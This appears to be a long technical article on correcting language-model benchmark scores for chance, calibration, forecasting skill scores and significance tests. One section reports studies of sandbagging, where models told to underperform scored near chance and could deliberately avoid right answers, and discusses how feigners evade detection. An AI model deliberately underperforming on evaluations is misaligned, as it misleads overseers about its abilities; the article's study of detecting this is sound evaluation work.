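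The lower limit also helps catch mistakes. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi and asked each for its confidence that the answer was "yes". That confidence can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, but GPT-5.2 went below 50% only once. If it had expected "yes" almost every time, its accuracy would have been about 40%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", but it was 65.3%. It almost certainly reported confidence in whichever answer it gave, so a "no" with 95% confidence counted as a 95% forecast of "yes".

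The published tables support this explanation. One lists GPT-5.2's "accuracy" as 33.7% when its confidence was above 90%, but another implies that about 72% of those answers were right. The 33.7% is evidently the share of questions that resolved "yes". GPT-5.2's reported ECE of 0.395, the worst of the five, is therefore mostly an artefact. The model was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 80.1%, about 15 points above its accuracy, but that gap doesn't support Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning made calibration much worse.

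### Does rescaling the confidence help?

One could rescale confidence in the same way as accuracy:

r = (q − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

A model that guesses and reports chance-level confidence then has r = 0 at every option count, and a model that reports certainty always has r = 1. An evaluator who measures calibration on this scale has to rescale accuracy too. Otherwise, a model guessing between two options would have r = 0 but be right half the time, so it would look severely underconfident.

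In the example with 60% confidence, rescaling puts the two groups in different bins, so their errors no longer cancel. The two-option answers have r = 0.20 and a chance-corrected accuracy of 0, while the ten-option answers have r = 0.56 and a chance-corrected accuracy of 0.67.

Rescaling only changes which answers share a bin, so other errors can still cancel out. Two-option answers with 60% confidence and ten-option answers with 28% confidence both have a rescaled confidence of r = 0.20. If 50% of the two-option answers and 46% of the ten-option answers are right, their corrected accuracies are 0 and 0.40. With equal numbers of each, the average corrected accuracy is 0.20, which matches r, so the bin shows no calibration error.

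Rescaling also makes confidence less useful for deciding whether to check an answer, because the same r can mean different chances of being right. For example, r = 0.20 can mean 60% on a two-option question or 28% on a ten-option question. A model that narrows ten options to two and says 50% gets r = 0.44, while one that guesses between two options and says 50% gets r = 0, although both answers are equally likely to be right. Rescaling also doubles every gap on two-option questions, including gaps caused by random error. Separate ECEs on the original scale avoid these problems.

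Kissling and colleagues tested a related measure, the margin between the probabilities of the top two options, which equals r when there are only two options. Using the margin as the confidence reduced Llama-3.1-8B's adaptive calibration error, a version of ECE in which every bin holds the same number of answers, from 0.086 to 0.040. However, they compared the margin with raw accuracy. A model that guesses and gives every option the same probability has a margin of zero but is right 1/k of the time, so its error would be 0.02 with 60 options and 0.5 with two. The margin worked well on their questions partly because most of them had a low chance level, and the result may not hold for yes-or-no questions.

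### What happens when only the option count changes?

The little controlled evidence on this comes from small models. Kissling and colleagues took questions with 60 possible answers, sampled subsets of different sizes and averaged the results over three samples. For generative models with under a billion parameters, calibration error fell substantially as the researchers added wrong options, because confidence fell faster than accuracy. In larger models the effect was weaker, and for Qwen3.5-4B the error first rose. It levelled off after 15 to 20 options.

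They also compared these questions, cut down to five options, with a four-option test called FACTOR. Models with similar accuracy had similar calibration errors on the two tests. For example, gpt2-large had an accuracy of 49.0% and an error of 0.33 on the five-option questions, and opt-6.7b had 49.3% and 0.323 on FACTOR. This supports their view that FACTOR's short option lists explain most of its higher errors. It is weaker evidence that longer lists make models better judges of their own knowledge, because the gap between confidence and accuracy tends to shrink when both get small.

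Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, found severe overconfidence with a longer list of options, though for a technical reason. They studied Laya, a small model that reads a text, a question and a list of options, and gives each option a probability. Laya adjusts its confidence by dividing the options' scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 raises its confidence, and one above 1 lowers it. Laya has separate temperatures for different option counts, which in principle prevents errors at one count from cancelling errors at another.

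The stored temperature for 11 or more options was about 0.1, which the software raised to its minimum of 0.5. With 12 options, Laya's confidence was 95% and its accuracy 74%. The best temperature for those questions would have been about 2.2. Averaging over all option counts could have hidden this fault.

Khan and colleagues also kept each question fixed while adding options. Every doubling of the list multiplied the odds of the right answer over a given wrong one by between 1.3 and 7.9. Those odds would have stayed the same if the new options had taken an equal proportion of probability from each existing one. Calibration on short lists therefore doesn't reliably predict calibration on longer ones. It can also differ between question types with the same number of options. Khan and colleagues used one 12-option question type to build sets of answers meant to contain the right one 90% of the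 time, but on another 12-option type, a fine-tuned Laya's sets contained it only 84% of the time.

Other studies pool questions with different numbers of options. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) tested eight models on 213 items with two to six options. Correcting for the model's preference for certain answer labels and adjusting the temperature lowered Qwen3-32B's ECE from 0.140 to 0.091. Both figures cover all the items, so they don't show whether the improvement held at each option count.

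### Skill scores and their references

The Brier skill score compares a forecaster with a reference forecast on the same questions:

skill = 1 − (Σ B_i)/(Σ R_i)

Here B_i is the forecaster's Brier score on question i and R_i is the reference's. A perfect forecaster gets 1 and the reference gets 0.

For multiple-choice questions, the natural reference gives every option the same probability, so R_i is 1 − 1/k in the all-options form. At any option count, a guesser who reports these equal probabilities has an average skill of 0, and one who picks at random but always claims certainty averages −1. An all-options score of 0.40 corresponds to a skill of 20% with two options but 56% with ten.

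For yes-or-no forecasts, the usual Brier score is the squared error of the probability of "yes", and base rates play the role of option counts. If a share b of questions resolve "yes", always forecasting b scores b(1 − b), which is 0.25 at a base rate of 50% but only 0.0475 at 5%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions of each kind and a forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin tosses. This forecaster's average Brier score is 0.125, compared with 0.149 for someone who knows only the base rates. The forecaster's skill score, as defined above, is 16% with pooled correction but 50% with grouped correction, which averages the skill on the two groups.

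*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) shows how much the reference matters. Six models answered questions from the prediction market Polymarket without search or background information. The table covers about 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025. The base-rate reference scores about 0.216, so the rarer outcome occurred about 32% of the time.

| Model | Brier score | Skill against always saying 50% | Skill against the base rate |
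|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 27% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 24% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 23% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.210 | 16% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.234 | 6% | −8% |

Every model beats a constant forecast of 50%, but Qwen2.5-7B does worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, and Qwen2.5-32B is statistically indistinguishable from one. The "random predictor" in *Foresight Arena* (2026) is an even easier reference than the 50% forecast. It outputs a random number between 0 and 1 and scores 0.333, which almost any cautious forecaster will beat.

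Base rates also complicate comparisons between periods. Sonnet 4.5's skill fell slightly, from 16% on questions that resolved before 2025 to 14% on later ones, which covered events after its training data was collected. Its Brier score still improved, from 0.196 to 0.186, because the earlier outcomes were closer to evenly split, with a base-rate score of 0.233.

Base rates can also distort comparisons between topics. Li and colleagues report that scores vary much more between event categories than between Claude models. Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports. But if 15% of the weather questions had resolved "yes", a constant forecast of 15% would have scored 0.128, about the same as the model. Without each category's base rate, we can learn little from the comparison about where the model has skill.

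A skill score against the base rate can also be split into two parts. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) gives the formula

skill = (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty

Resolution measures how well forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, reliability is the squared calibration error, and uncertainty is b(1 − b). For an Opus model on the later questions, Li and colleagues report a resolution of 0.034, a reliability of 0.012 and an uncertainty of 0.215, which gives a skill of 10%. Perfect calibration would have raised the skill only to 16%, so the larger problem was separating likely events from unlikely ones. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that such decompositions don't readily apply to questions on many different topics, and the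 questions Li and colleagues used come from nine domains.

A reference can use a separate base rate for each question category instead of one overall rate. In Nel's Kalshi questions, for example, 20.8% of election questions resolved yes, compared with 60.0% of company questions. Claude Opus 4.5 used the whole range of probabilities on Nel's questions, as the prompt intended, and had a Brier score of 0.227.

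| Reference forecast | Its Brier score | Claude Opus 4.5's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 0.250 | 9% |
| Overall yes-rate, 40% | 0.240 | 5% |
| Yes-rate of each category | 0.224 | −1% |

The last reference has an unfair advantage because it uses rates calculated from the same outcomes it predicts, and some categories have fewer than ten questions. Correcting for this raises its score to roughly 0.234 and Claude's skill to 3%. With only 300 questions, none of these skill values is clearly different from zero. Still, a reference based on the overall rate gives credit for just knowing that some categories resolve "yes" more often, which is another case of false skill from pooling.

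### The newest forecasting results

Questions without a list of options need a different reference point. In *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), AI agents read three months of news in order and forecast 330 events in their own words. An agent that makes no forecast scores zero. The best agent, GPT-5.5, had 25% accuracy and a positive score, while the open-weight models scored below zero in their standard setups. An agent that gives one answer per question, always with probability p, and is right on a share a of questions averages 2ap − p², which is negative when p is more than twice a. At 25% accuracy, then, always forecasting with confidence above 50% scores worse than making no forecast. This zero point wouldn't suit two-option questions, because a uniform forecast would score 0.5 on them.

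ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with expert "superforecasters", reports a Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so that always predicting 50% scores 50%. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. On questions from prediction markets, a system from Cassi AI ranked above them for the first time. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustment.

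Forecasters on the market questions can see a recent market price, which is a much stronger reference than 50%. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that copying this price would have scored 70.9 in August 2026. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Both scores look skilful compared with 50, but copying the price would have scored higher. Cassi's system, at 76.6, and the superforecasters, at 75.6, scored higher than copying.

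Dominus also compared 527 forecasters with the market price on the day their forecasts were due. Of these, 442 were significantly worse, and none was significantly better after allowing for the number of tests. The due-date price is hard to beat because it was ten days newer than the price in the prompts and had a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the older price.

The published index also shifts as the questions change. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although neither their forecasts nor their advantage over the market price had changed. The score fell because the index adds that advantage to the average difficulty of all the market questions, which had risen.

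Direct comparisons on the same questions avoid this problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within random error (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Unequal base rates can't explain the narrowing gap because both teams forecast the same events. However, a head-to-head score doesn't show how far either team was ahead of a simple base-rate forecast.

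## How can one tell whether a model is above, at or below chance?

A model that scores above the chance level may just have been lucky. To judge how likely that is, one needs to know how much guessers' scores vary. If every question has the same number of options, the number of correct guesses follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. On a mixed benchmark, the probability of a correct guess differs between questions, so the total follows the Poisson-binomial distribution instead. For independent guesses on questions with k options,

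mean = Σ 1/k

variance = Σ (1/k)(1 − 1/k)

where both sums run over all the questions.

Suppose a model gets 48 questions right on a benchmark with 60 two-option and 40 five-option questions. Random guessing would get 30 + 8 = 38 right on average. The variance of the guessing score is 60 × 0.25 + 40 × 0.16 = 21.4, so the standard deviation is 4.6, and 48 is about 2.2 standard deviations above chance.

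To get the exact probability, a program can add one question at a time. If P(j) is the probability of j correct guesses so far, a new question with k options changes it to

P(j)(1 − 1/k) + P(j − 1)/k

After all 100 questions, the probabilities for 48 or more add up to about 2%, so one guesser in 50 would do this well.

The result looks very different if the evaluator gets the option counts wrong:

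| Assumed options | Expected from guessing | Standard deviation | 48 right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true mix | 38 | 4.6 | 2.2 SD above chance |
| 3.2 for every question (the average) | 31.3 | 4.6 | 3.6 SD above |
| Five for every question | 20 | 4.0 | 7.0 SD above |
| Two for every question | 50 | 5.0 | 0.4 SD below |

Under the five-option assumption, even a guesser with exactly 38 right answers would seem to be 4.5 standard deviations above chance.

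A binomial test that uses the correct average chance level, 38%, is nearly as good as the exact test. It slightly overstates the spread (4.9 instead of 4.6), which makes it conservative. Both tests require 47 right answers for significance at the 5% level.

Counting right answers isn't always the most sensitive test, because a right answer is harder to get by luck on a five-option question than on a two-option one. If a model knows the same small share of answers at every option count, the most sensitive test gives k − 1 points for a right answer on a k-option question and takes off 1 for a wrong one. A guesser averages 0, with a variance of k − 1 per question. A model that got 30 of the two-option and 18 of the five-option questions right would be 3.4 standard deviations above chance on this test. One that got 40 and 8 right would be 1.3 above. Both have 48 right answers, so the choice of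 test can change the conclusion, and evaluators should make it before they see the results.

The Poisson-binomial distribution also applies to one question asked in several versions. Cavalin and colleagues calculated that someone who guesses afresh each time has a 0.6% chance of getting at least six of ten five-option versions right. But one score they report counts a medical question as correct if the model gets more than half of 26 versions right, and those versions have two, three or five options. A guesser would do that about 2% of the time, compared with about 0.01% if all 26 versions had five options.

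### Error bars for corrected scores

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing a standard error with every score. For raw accuracy A on n questions, the standard error is √(A(1 − A)/n), or 5.0 percentage points for 48 right answers out of 100.

Pooled correction subtracts a constant, the chance score c, and divides by 1 − c, so it multiplies the standard error by 1/(1 − c). In the example, c is 0.38 and the factor is 1.61. The corrected score is 16.1% with a standard error of 8.1 points, so its 95% interval runs from just above 0 to 32%. The correction multiplies the score's distance from chance by the same factor, so the evidence that the model is above chance is as strong as it was before the correction.

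For per-question correction, the standard error is the standard deviation of the corrected question scores divided by √n. Putting the corrected average into the formula for raw accuracy makes the error bars too narrow, because a wrong answer scores below zero. For a model that knows half the answers to 100 two-option questions, the formula gives a standard error of 5.0 points instead of 8.7. Miller noticed that the technical report on Llama 3 used the same formula for scores with partial credit, where it tends to make error bars too wide.

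When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference between their scores on each question. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, and taking differences removes this shared variation. In the earlier example, A's lead over B after per-question correction was 8.9 points, with a standard error of 9.5 if their results were independent. If their question scores had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 6.8 and the lead would still not be significant.

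### Questions that share a passage

All these standard errors assume independent questions, but reading tests often ask several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. With D_g as the sum, over the questions in group g, of each score minus the overall average, it is approximately

(1/n) √(Σ D_g²)

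DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula, so the questions were only as informative as about 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering increased the standard error by only 10%. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, computes clustered standard errors.

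Repeated answers to one question also form a group. Gabay and colleagues reported that Llama 3 8B's score of 31.0% on university exams was not significantly above their chance level of 28%, but didn't show a test. Their percentages imply 170 multiple-choice questions, and they asked each one ten times. The score would be 2.8 standard deviations above chance if all 1,700 answers were independent, but only 0.9 if the model always repeated its first answer to each question, because there would then be only 170 independent results.

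The second figure is right for a guesser who picks an arbitrary option and repeats it, so Gabay and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable if the model's answers were mostly stable.

### The best of several prompts

Evaluators often try several prompts and report the best result. Comparing that result with the average guesser is unfair, because the best of several guessers also beats the average. If F(j) is the probability that one guesser gets at most j questions right, the probability that all of g independent guessers get at most j right is F(j)^g. The expected number of right answers for the best of them is

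Σ j [F(j)^g − F(j − 1)^g]

On the 100-question benchmark, a single guesser averages 38 right answers, but the best of ten guessers averages about 45 and has about a 19% chance of reaching 48. The best of 200 averages about 51. A score of 48 is therefore fairly good evidence of knowledge if it comes from a single prompt, but not if it is the best of 200 prompts.

Yauney and Mimno proposed this comparison in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) and measured how often it matters. They tested six compressed models with about 7 billion parameters on 16 tasks from BIG-bench, with up to 200 questions per task. For each combination of model, task and number of worked examples in the prompt, they tried up to 200 choices of examples and kept the best score. Of the 288 best scores, 255 beat the usual chance level, but 56 of these (22%) did not beat the best score expected from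 one random guesser per choice of examples. Without compression, the share was 16%.

Those small models were often close to chance. When Yauney and Mimno applied the same comparison to published results from two other groups, only 3% to 10% of the above-chance scores failed it. The correction therefore matters most for weak models, hard tasks and small test sets. The best of ten guessers averages 57.5% on 100 two-option questions, but with 1,000 questions it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best to average that score.

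They also checked whether the stricter comparison predicts results on new questions. They chose the best prompt on three-quarters of a task's questions and tested it on the rest. Prompts that had beaten the usual chance level beat it again 81% of the time, compared with 92% for prompts that had beaten the stricter baseline. However, the stricter baseline ruled out about a fifth of the prompts that beat chance on the new questions, while the usual one ruled out 2%.

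The method assumes that the guessers are independent. Two prompts given to one model usually produce many of the same answers, so ten prompts offer fewer chances to score well by luck than ten independent guessers, which makes the baseline too strict. Testing the chosen prompt once on fresh questions avoids this because the ordinary chance level applies again. For benchmarks with mixed option counts, Yauney and Mimno's software replaces the binomial distribution with the Poisson-binomial, though they left closer study of that case to others.

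Always giving the same answer is also a guessing strategy. Choosing the best fixed answer after seeing the answer key is another way of taking the highest of several scores. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which tests a language model tuned for longevity research, reports this baseline alongside the average of 1/k, where k is the number of answer options. On one task with a chance level of 20%, the best fixed answer scores 25%.

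### Showing that a model is at chance

A result that isn't significantly above chance doesn't show that the model is at chance, because the test may have been too small to detect what the model knows. If a model gets 40 of the 100 questions right, its score is only 0.4 standard deviations above chance. Its corrected score is 3%, with a 95% interval from −12% to 19%, so the model could know almost a fifth of the answers.

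Showing that a model is at chance requires an equivalence test. The evaluator decides how much knowledge would be negligible, for example knowing 5% of the answers, and then tests whether the model's score is significantly below what a model with that much knowledge would get. A full equivalence test also sets a lower limit, but the upper limit is what matters for claims that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

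Such tests need many questions. Let d be the share of known answers that counts as negligible. For a model that really does guess to have an 80% chance of passing at the 5% significance level, the test needs roughly

6.2/((k − 1)d²)

questions. With d at 5%, that is about 2,500 two-option questions, 820 four-option ones or 275 ten-option ones.

This distinction affects claims that a model has lost hazardous knowledge because its score is near 25%. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced four-option tests of such knowledge and a training method, CUT, for removing it. They reported that CUT lowered two models to nearly random accuracy in biology and cybersecurity. Their version of the benchmark had 1,520 biology questions and 2,225 cybersecurity questions. Later researchers used a version of WMDP-Bio with 1,273 questions. The last column below is a one-sided 95% upper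 limit, which assumes the questions are independent.

| Model and subject | Raw score after CUT | Distance from 25% | Corrected, before | Corrected, after | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 29.3% | +3.9 SD | 54.0% | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | 24.9% | −0.1 SD | 23.9% | −0.1% | 1.9% |
| Yi-34B, biology | 30.9% | +5.3 SD | 68.4% | 7.9% | 10.5% |
| Yi-34B, cybersecurity | 29.2% | +4.6 SD | 27.7% | 5.6% | 7.7% |

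Three of the four scores are clearly above chance, and only Zephyr's cybersecurity score passes an equivalence test with a 5% margin. With a 10% margin, all but Yi's biology score pass. A score can therefore be significantly above chance and still be close enough to it for a given purpose. But the 29.2% figure doesn't show the difference in how much the method achieved. Yi kept a fifth of its corrected score in cybersecurity and about a ninth in biology.

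The small excess over 25% in biology may not reflect hazardous knowledge, since WMDP-Bio's options contain clues to the answers. Passing an equivalence test shows only that the model doesn't reveal the knowledge in this format. Li and colleagues trained a related model, Mistral-7B, on general computing texts after CUT, and it recovered its performance on the cybersecurity questions. So a chance-level score is weak evidence of what someone could get out of a model whose weights are public.

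### Scores below chance

A guesser scores below chance about as often as above it, but rarely far below. On 100 two-option questions, a guesser would get 35 or fewer right about twice in a thousand tries. A score that low means the choices depend on the right answers in some way, because choices unrelated to them would average 50%. One explanation is that the test-taker recognises the right answers and avoids them.

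Psychologists use this reasoning to detect people who feign memory loss or sensory deficits. In the Test of Memory Malingering, described in *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, a person sees 50 drawings and then picks each one from a pair. Someone with no memory of the drawings would get about 25 right, so a score significantly below that suggests feigning. The test also uses a higher threshold of 45 right answers, because the task is easier than it looks and people with real impairments usually do well. *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* describes a version for criminal suspects, with questions about details of the crime.

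A below-chance score is strong evidence of feigning, but many feigners don't produce one. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that such tests catch 40% to 60% of people told to feign and correctly clear about 95% of honest ones. Nearly half of feigners deliberately mix right and wrong answers to score near chance. In the paper's own experiment, 73 students who did this while pretending to be colour-blind were indistinguishable from real guessers by the number of right answers alone. The order of the answers exposed some of them, because people who try to look random switch between right and wrong too often.

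The parallel in AI evaluation is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three small models to underperform on ten-option questions in four subjects. None of the 12 scores was below chance. When Cacioli asked for the least likely answer, two of the models scored as low as 2% to 3%, so they could recognise right answers well enough to avoid them. As with people, not scoring below chance isn't evidence of honest effort. These were small models openly told to underperform, and stronger ones may behave differently.

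Ten-option questions are also a poor format for this purpose. If a model avoids the right answer on a share v of n questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is

v√(n/(k − 1))

standard deviations below chance. With 200 questions and v at 20%, that is 2.8 standard deviations with two options but only 0.9 with ten. For knowledge the effect is reversed, since a model that knows a share t of the answers is t√(n(k − 1)) standard deviations above chance. Long lists of options make knowledge easier to detect, and short lists make avoidance easier to detect.

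On a mixed benchmark, it is best to compare a model's score with chance separately for each number of options. If a model gets 15 of 60 two-option questions and 23 of 40 five-option questions right, its total is 38, exactly the expected score from random guessing. But it is 3.9 standard deviations below chance on the two-option questions and 5.9 above chance on the five-option ones.

A model can score below chance without concealing the right answer, or even knowing it. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied a small model, Pythia 160M, at different stages of training. The model had to complete sentences that mention one person twice and another once. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John hands someone a drink, the right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Early in training, the model preferred the right name 31.7% of the time, against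 a chance level of 50%. In nine other training runs, the lowest scores averaged 27.7%.

Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the model's preference for the wrong name to components that copy the repeated name, which happened to be the wrong answer. When they replaced those components' output with an average from sentences without a repeated name, the preference weakened. Later in training, other components learned to suppress the repeated name, and accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

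Scoring errors can also put a model below chance, and evaluators should rule them out first. If someone reverses the answer key of a two-option test, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 10%. If the key of a four-option test is off by one position, so that it lists B where A is right, the same model scores about 3%, assuming its mistakes are spread evenly. A table of the model's answers against the key reveals both faults, because most answers will be wrong in the same way. With either fault, better models also score lower than weaker ones.

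A fault in the program that reads the answers usually affects scores differently. If the program can't read some answers and counts them as wrong, as evaluators sometimes do with refusals, a guesser's score falls in proportion. This might explain why Mathstral 7B, another model that Gabay and colleagues tested, scored 21.9% when guessing would give 28%. A guesser would score about 21.9% if the program failed to read 22% of its answers. Counting the unreadable answers would show whether this happened.

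## Would other questions or scoring rules make correction unnecessary?

All the corrections so far remove an estimate of luck from the results of a finished test. An evaluator could instead change the questions or the scoring so that guessing adds almost nothing to the score, or adds the same amount on every question. Several methods come close to this, but most also change what the test measures.

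### A hundred options

Offering more answers is the most direct way to make guessing worthless. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) gave five models lists of 4 to 100 Korean sentences and asked which sentence contained a spelling or spacing error. It used 30 faulty sentences and tested each one 1,000 times at every list length, each time with a new random selection and order of correct sentences. The table shows the harder version of the test.

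| Model | 4 options, raw | 100 options, raw | 4 options, corrected | 100 options, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% | 98.4% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 96.4% | 71.4% |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 90.1% | 20.4% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 81.2% | 14.0% | 74.9% | 13.1% |

With a hundred options, correcting for chance lowers a score by about one point at most, so evaluators could skip the correction. But if the extra options had only removed lucky guesses, the corrected scores would be the same in both columns. EXAONE 4.0's score fell by 67 points before correction and 62 after, so luck explains very little of the drop.

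A likelier cause is that each added sentence gives the model another chance to find an error that isn't there. If Gemini 3 Pro independently misjudged each correct sentence at the rate implied by its four-option score, it would score 67% with a hundred options. The know-or-guess model predicts 98%, and the real score is between the two. The longer test therefore measures a different skill, which is comparing a hundred similar sentences without a serious mistake.

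The two weakest models also stopped judging the sentences evenly. About 63% of HyperCLOVA X Think's answers were among the first ten sentences, which contained only about 10% of the errors. To check whether long prompts were the cause, Lee and Son padded the prompts with irrelevant text. The Gemini and A.X-4.0 scores varied by less than 14 points with the kind and position of the padding, but HyperCLOVA X Think's varied by 47 points in the easier version.

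Spelling suits this format because any correctly spelled sentence can serve as a wrong answer. Few subjects offer 99 answers that are tempting but definitely wrong. The ranking is also based on only 30 faulty sentences, and reusing them in other lists can't show how the models would do on different errors.

### Adding options to an existing test

In *Turkish MMLU Pro*, Bayram (2026) tried to expand an ordinary exam collection by adding five options to each of 12,000 five-option questions. A language model chose the new options from a list of candidates borrowed from other questions on the same subject, and it had to pick five even if none were suitable.

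On 981 questions that GPT-6 Astra answered in both versions, its accuracy fell from 93.7% with five options to 83.1% with ten. Under the know-or-guess model, it should have fallen by 0.8 points. GPT-6 Astra chose a borrowed option on 102 of the 115 questions that it got right only with five options.

Some of those borrowed options were probably correct. If a question asks which animal is not a mammal, an option borrowed from a question about birds may be as good an answer as the official one. Accuracy fell by 24.4 points on questions worded negatively like this, compared with 5.9 on the others. Two reviewers checked 200 of the expanded questions. The first found more than one defensible answer in 47 of them, and the second in 31. Their final judgments weren't independent, and 25 of the second reviewer's cases remained unresolved. Bayram also shuffled and relabelled the options, which may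 have contributed to the drop. He doesn't recommend the expanded test for ranking models.

Testing specialists have long doubted that more options make a better test (Rodriguez, 2005, and Gierl and colleagues, 2017, both cited by Bayram). Rodriguez reviewed 80 years of research and concluded that three options are usually best. Plausible wrong answers are hard to write, and fewer options per question leave room for more questions.

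The variance formula for corrected scores leads to a similar number. Suppose an evaluator can afford to write T options in total, and so T/k questions with k options each. If a model knows a share t of the answers, the squared standard error of its corrected score is

k(1 − t)(t + 1/(k − 1))/T

which is smallest at k = 1 + 1/√t. The best number is three if the model knows a quarter of the answers, and two and three are equally good if it knows half. With 300 options in total and t at one half, a hundred three-option questions give a standard error of 7.1 points, and thirty ten-option questions give 10.1. This argument assumes that options are the main expense. If good ones cost nothing, longer lists are more precise.

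### The same number of options everywhere

If every question has the same number of options, pooled and per-question correction give the same score, and raw accuracy gives the same ranking. Bayram reports that questions in TUMLU, a test for Turkic languages, were converted to four options.

Giving every question the same number of options is harder when the benchmark's shortest lists are very short. If some questions have only two options, an evaluator has to drop them, write more options for them or cut all the other questions to two. For a model that knows half the answers, cutting a ten-option question to two multiplies the variance of its corrected score by about 2.5, so the benchmark would need about 2.5 times as many such questions for the same precision. The corrected score also depends on which wrong answers remain. When Guo and colleagues removed wrong answers from MMLU-Pro questions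 at random, corrected scores rose as the lists got shorter.

Inventing options brings back Bayram's problem. He suggests adding fewer options, or rejecting the question, when five suitable ones can't be found. Adding fewer would give the benchmark mixed option counts again, but those are easy to correct for question by question, while no formula can fix a question with two right answers.

### "None of the above"

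*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) makes tests harder without adding options. It replaces one randomly chosen option with "None of the above", which becomes the right answer if the option removed was the right one. Each question still has k options, so the chance level is still 1/k, and a benchmark with mixed option counts needs the same correction as before.

Across 18 open-weight models, average accuracy on several well-known benchmarks fell by 7.2 to 19.7 points. The ranking also changed, and Qwen2.5-7B went from 2 points behind Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, to 12 points behind it. Accuracy still fell when models reasoned step by step before answering, by 1.4 to 14.6 points on MMLU and two related benchmarks.

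The chance level didn't change, so these drops can't come from fewer lucky guesses. Elhady and colleagues attribute them to the extra reasoning needed to notice that the right answer is missing. But the models may instead have been biased against choosing "None of the above" even when it was right, as people sometimes are.

Reluctance alone could produce a drop of this size. Suppose a model scores 70.8%, the average in the study, on a four-option test. Under the know-or-guess model, it knows 61% of the answers. If it never chooses "None of the above", it gets every question wrong where the right answer was removed, which is a quarter of the test. On the rest, it guesses among three options when it doesn't know the answer. Its score falls by 15 points to 55.5%, even though it still recognises every right answer it knows. Separate scores for questions with and without the original right answer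 would help tell the two explanations apart.

The method also doesn't suit every question. Some ask for the best of several acceptable answers, and if the program removed the best one, the next best would be right instead of "None of the above". Elhady and colleagues used a classifier to find such questions, about 20% of MMLU, and left them unchanged.

### Free answers checked against a reference

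Chandak and colleagues, who showed how much a classifier can learn from MMLU-Pro's options alone, propose removing the options. In their method, which they call answer matching, the model answers in its own words and a second language model checks whether the answer matches a reference answer. This differs from asking a language model to judge whether an answer is right without a reference.

They compared the methods on the hardest questions in MATH, where a program can reliably check free-form answers. The table shows each method's agreement, measured by Scott's pi, with that program about which questions Qwen2.5-7B got right.

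| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable answer text, without showing the options | 0.07 |

Lucky guesses can explain only part of the low figure for multiple choice. Suppose the model knows 52% of the answers, roughly what answer matching found, and guesses among four options on the rest. It would be right by luck on 12% of the questions, and pi would still be about 0.75. The other disagreements must have other causes. For example, a model can rule out options or work backwards from them, and it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on another.

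Judging each option separately gave nearly the right total, about 50%, but a pi of only 0.43, because it gave the model credit on many of the wrong questions. Similarly, correcting for chance can bring an average closer to the share of answers a model knows, but it can't identify which right answers were lucky guesses.

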